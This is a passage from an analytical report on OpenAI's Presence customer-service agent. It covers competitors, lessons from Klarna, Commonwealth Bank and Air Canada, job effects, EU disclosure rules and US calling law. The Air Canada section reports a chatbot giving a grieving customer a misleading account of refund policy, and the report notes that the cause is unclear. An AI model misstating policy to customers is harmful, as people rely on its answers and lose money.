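Presence uses OpenAI's models, whereas Sierra and Decagon can use whichever model does best on a task, or switch when a supplier raises its prices. They can also choose a model that runs in the country where the customer must keep its data. A company that expects the best model to change every few months therefore has a strong reason to buy from an independent seller.

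Each time a seller changes models, though, it has to repeat its tests. OpenAI also has an advantage over the independents because its engineers work alongside the researchers who train its models.

An independent seller doesn't free the customer from lock-in either. Contrary Research lists the cost of leaving Sierra among Sierra's competitive strengths. A Sierra customer can change models fairly easily but may still find it hard to move to Decagon. EMARKETER suggests that companies build their own layer for coordinating agents, with Presence as one option among several. That would give a large bank more freedom, but a company with few programmers might just replace one difficult project with another.

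Salesforce has a different advantage: it already holds many companies' customer records. An agent that settles a billing dispute needs the customer's history, and the company has already set in Salesforce which employees may see or change it. Salesforce can also add agents to an existing contract. Contrary Research considers this a major risk for Sierra, and it applies equally to Presence.

The advantage has limits. Payment records may be in a separate billing system, which Agentforce would have to connect to just as Presence would. Salesforce has also started to open its records to other companies' agents. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it was making its data and workflows available to "every agent, model, and interface", according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 shines amid AI demand*. If it does, a buyer could keep its records in Salesforce and use another company's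 agent, though Salesforce would still set the price of that access.

### Competitors' moves up to December 2026

Sierra's November announcement emphasises payment for outcomes, the choice of models and agents that "can go live in weeks". It doesn't mention Presence, but all three features distinguish Sierra's offer from a negotiated project that uses only OpenAI's models. Stanciuc reported that Zendesk, which sells software for support teams, was also moving towards charging for outcomes.

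Salesforce has completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a start-up that makes customer-service agents, and agreed to buy another, Cresta, for $2.7 billion, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). It agreed to buy Fin in June, so that purchase was not a response to Presence. The Cresta deal came in November, but it may not have been a response either, since Salesforce already had good reasons to expand in a growing market.

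Salesforce is also working more closely with OpenAI. On 2 December it introduced ChatGPTforce, which lets employees use ChatGPT to work with their company's Salesforce records under the existing permissions. It has similar arrangements with Microsoft and with Anthropic, whose version, Claudeforce, connects Claude to Agentforce. These products mainly help employees, so Salesforce can work with all three suppliers while competing with OpenAI to answer customers' calls.

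Anthropic also has a business, Enterprise AI Services, that helps companies put AI to work. EMARKETER groups it with Presence as a managed alternative to buying a model alone. Google's cloud business has sold software for automating contact centres since before ChatGPT existed. A large company can therefore ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to bid for the same project and use their offers to negotiate with Sierra or Salesforce.

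## Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Air Canada: what earlier customer-service AI showed

Many companies used AI for customer service before OpenAI launched Presence. A few, including Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Air Canada, had public problems with it between 2022 and 2025. Buyers can still learn from these problems, because only some of them came from the software.

### Klarna: cutting costs too far

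Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a $40 million gain from the chatbot and had changed its hiring in a way that disadvantaged almost everyone except engineers.

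Klarna paused hiring for more than a year while it worked on AI. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes his new promise to customers of "always a human if you want". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) also cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return.

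Klarna kept the chatbot, though. In an interview that OODA Loop excerpted, Siemiatkowski said it still handled about 1.3 million errands a month, which used to take 800 people. Klarna hired the new employees for harder conversations. By late 2025, it had raised its estimate of the chatbot's work to the equivalent of 853 employees.

These staff equivalents may be too high. Equating 1.3 million errands a month with the work of 800 people assumes that each person would handle about 1,600. But the chatbot takes the easy questions, which people also answer faster. If an easy question takes a person half as long as an average one, the chatbot is doing the work of 400 people.

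Klarna's satisfaction figures have a similar weakness. The company reported no drop in satisfaction and later said customers rated the chatbot about as highly as a person. But an analyst told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Both accounts could be true. If the chatbot handles the easy questions and people handle the hard ones, the chatbot should score higher, so equal ratings would be a weak result.

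In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that AI would keep answering easy questions while human help became a "VIP experience". Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna was recruiting some of its service staff from its own customers, who could take shifts much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski also doubted that AI would ever fully replace people in customer service. CX Foundation (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed with him on this.

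Klarna has since given AI more to do. On 17 November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of* (2026) reports that Klarna intends it to help with shopping, returns and bookings, and that only a few early users had access at first.

Presence could have helped Klarna with some of this. For example, the chatbot at first couldn't tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services. Codex might have found that gap in the session logs, and an escalation rule could have sent those customers to a person in the meantime.

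But an escalation rule helps only if enough people are free to answer, as with IAG's storm calls, and a company that buys Presence might stop hiring, as Klarna did. The company also decides what counts as success. Siemiatkowski blamed Klarna's poor quality on judging the service mainly by its cost, and a company using Presence could easily do the same, especially as OpenAI advertises the product partly by citing a fall in handoffs to people.

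### Commonwealth Bank: the jobs it still needed

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what each caller wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist if needed. In July the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

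The staff's union called this "an outright lie". Its members said calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. When the bank would not share its call figures, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank withdrew the cuts in August.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The bank was vaguer, telling Information Age, an Australian technology news site, that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

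The bank and the union could both have been right. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week before the bank introduced the bot, and demand then rose by 3,000 calls a week. If the bot handled 2,000 of those, it would be working as the bank said, but staff would still have 1,000 more calls a week than before.

Even if demand had stayed flat, removing 2,000 calls a week would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. If 45 full-time employees each work 38 hours a week and spend two-thirds of that time on calls, their calls take up 1,140 hours a week in total. To replace those hours, the bot would have had to save 34 minutes of staff time on every call it removed, and simple enquiries rarely take that long. The bank may have expected other savings, but it did not publish them.

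Commonwealth Bank wrongly assumed that a working bot meant it needed fewer people. No guardrail would have prevented that mistake, and nothing in the dispute suggests that the bot gave callers wrong answers.

A staged release could have given the bank better evidence. With Presence, a company could send a random half of its calls to the agent for three months and the other half straight to staff, then compare how much staff time each half needed. Changes in demand would affect both halves equally, so the difference would be the staff time the agent saved. The company would still have to forecast future call volumes, and Presence would not stop it from cutting jobs before the trial ended.

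The bank has since replaced its older systems with a platform it built with Microsoft. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that the platform handled more than two million voice and message conversations a month. Microsoft describes a central agent that works out what each customer wants and chooses another AI or a human specialist to respond. The bank now plans to use it outside its retail business too, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

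### Air Canada: paying for a chatbot's advice

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the normal price, then applied well within the 90 days.

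Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the trip. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that explained this. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats his claim as negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, that he had reasonably relied on the statement, and that he had lost money as a result.

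The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for its whole website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, reasoning that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

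Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The damages should arguably have been slightly higher, because two sums in the decision are each wrong by $10 in the airline's favour.

The decision doesn't establish that a language model invented the policy, though people often cite the case as an example of that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the wrong answer into an older kind of chatbot.

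The ruling is also a weaker legal precedent than its fame suggests. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a note to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so another company with suitable terms might do better. Air Canada later said it would comply with the order.

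With Presence, Air Canada would have had to give the agent an approved bereavement policy before launch. It could also have tested the agent with an invented customer who asks for the discount after flying. These steps would probably have exposed the mistake if an employee had written the chatbot's answer.

It would be less reliable against a model that has the right policy and misstates it. Many of the checks in the billing case stop an agent from taking a wrong action, such as refunding too much. Air Canada's chatbot took no action, and the airline was liable for its advice alone. To stop a false promise, a guardrail has to check the agent's answer before the customer sees it and detect the error. Detecting it is hard when the answer is fluent and differs from the policy by a few words.

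The sum was small because only one customer made a claim. If the chatbot had told 1,000 customers the same thing and each had lost as much as Moffatt, the airline would have owed them about $650,000. Most would probably never have made a claim. Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot, but a person who gets the same advice by phone usually has no record of it, while the company may have a full transcript. A company that wants to treat its callers fairly should let them request a copy.

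The tribunal did not consider whether a chatbot's supplier should share the cost. If a court applied the same reasoning to a Presence agent, the company using it would have to pay the customer. The company could recover money from OpenAI only if their contract or local law allowed it.

### Effects on call-centre jobs

Mateusz Staniszewski of ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, thinks AI could put around 90% of call-centre workers out of a job. *Why Australians should be 'concerned' by AI taking over jobs* (Daffey, 2026) reported his forecast in November, along with union leader Rebecca Fawcett's response that Australians should be "very concerned". ElevenLabs profits if companies believe the forecast, and neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank has come close to that figure.

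An agent can also resolve most of a company's customer issues while saving less than half of its staff's time. Suppose a call centre receives 750 simple issues that take five minutes each and 250 difficult ones that take 20 minutes each. The simple issues take 62 hours and the difficult ones 83. An agent that resolved every simple issue would match the 75% that OpenAI reports for its own phone line, but it would save only 43% of the staff's time. The remaining employees would handle only difficult calls, which would make their job harder than before.

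Jobs can disappear without layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski told a podcast he expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in two years, so his forecast allows for some hiring. Layoff figures don't include the people who lose most, those who would have applied for the missing jobs.

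Contractors are easy to miss for a similar reason. Siemiatkowski says nobody at Klarna lost a job to the chatbot and that the company outsourced less work instead. The analyst who spoke to Customer Experience Dive said Klarna had laid off experienced service staff. Both may have been describing the same people, since someone who answers Klarna's chats for an outside firm can lose that work without being a Klarna employee.

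In Australia, Commonwealth Bank's reversal saved 45 jobs but did not stop the cuts. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported in November that the bank would probably have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. The union estimates that Australian banks have shed more than 10,000 jobs in two years, and it blames both AI and offshoring. Those figures cover all kinds of bank work and don't separate the two causes, so it's unclear from them how many call-centre workers AI has replaced.

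The chief executives of the four largest banks were due to answer questions in parliament that month about the cuts. Ed Husic, who chairs the committee, warned that directors' insurance might not cover boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences.

### The European duty to say that an agent is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people are clearly told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the first conversation. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026, 11 days after OpenAI launched Presence. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act did not change this date.

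The duty does not apply if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. That exception might cover a chat window labelled "AI assistant", but it is much less likely to cover a phone agent with a natural voice that introduces itself as Anna from billing. Companies will find the exception harder to rely on as the voices improve. It is safest for the agent to say in its first sentence that it is an AI. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

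The Act places this duty on the "provider", which can be the firm that develops a system or one that has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. With Presence, OpenAI builds the agent but the agent answers calls under the customer's name, so the contract should specify which of them is responsible for the disclosure.

Neither OpenAI's launch post nor its help page for Presence mentions the AI Act. Kobsik noted in August that it was unclear how OpenAI handled the Act's requirements. One possible reason is that none of the deployments OpenAI named was in the EU. A European buyer would have to raise the matter in the legal review that OpenAI includes in each deployment.

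Telling customers that they are talking to an AI only partly protects them. Both sides in the Air Canada case accepted that Moffatt was not chatting with an employee, and he relied on the chatbot's answer anyway. Article 50 doesn't require the answers to be right or give the customer a right to speak to a person.

### AI voices in American sales calls

American law affects outbound sales, another use OpenAI lists in its launch post. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the law, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, even if the AI can hold a conversation.

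A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before an AI agent calls them, and the FCC's rules require that consent to be in writing for marketing calls. The agent must also say which business is calling and offer a way to refuse further calls. The law doesn't restrict agents that answer customers' calls, so it has little effect on most of what Presence does today.

People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the company broke the law deliberately. An agent can make calls far faster than a sales team, so the damages could grow quickly. A company whose agent called 10,000 people without their consent could owe them $5 million.

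In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this law. A court could in theory disagree with the FCC and decide that an AI voice isn't artificial, but a company would be unwise to rely on that when planning a sales campaign.

A Presence customer that wants to make sales calls should put the consent check in the software that dials the number. If the check is only an instruction to the agent, the company may already have broken the law by the time the agent starts to speak.
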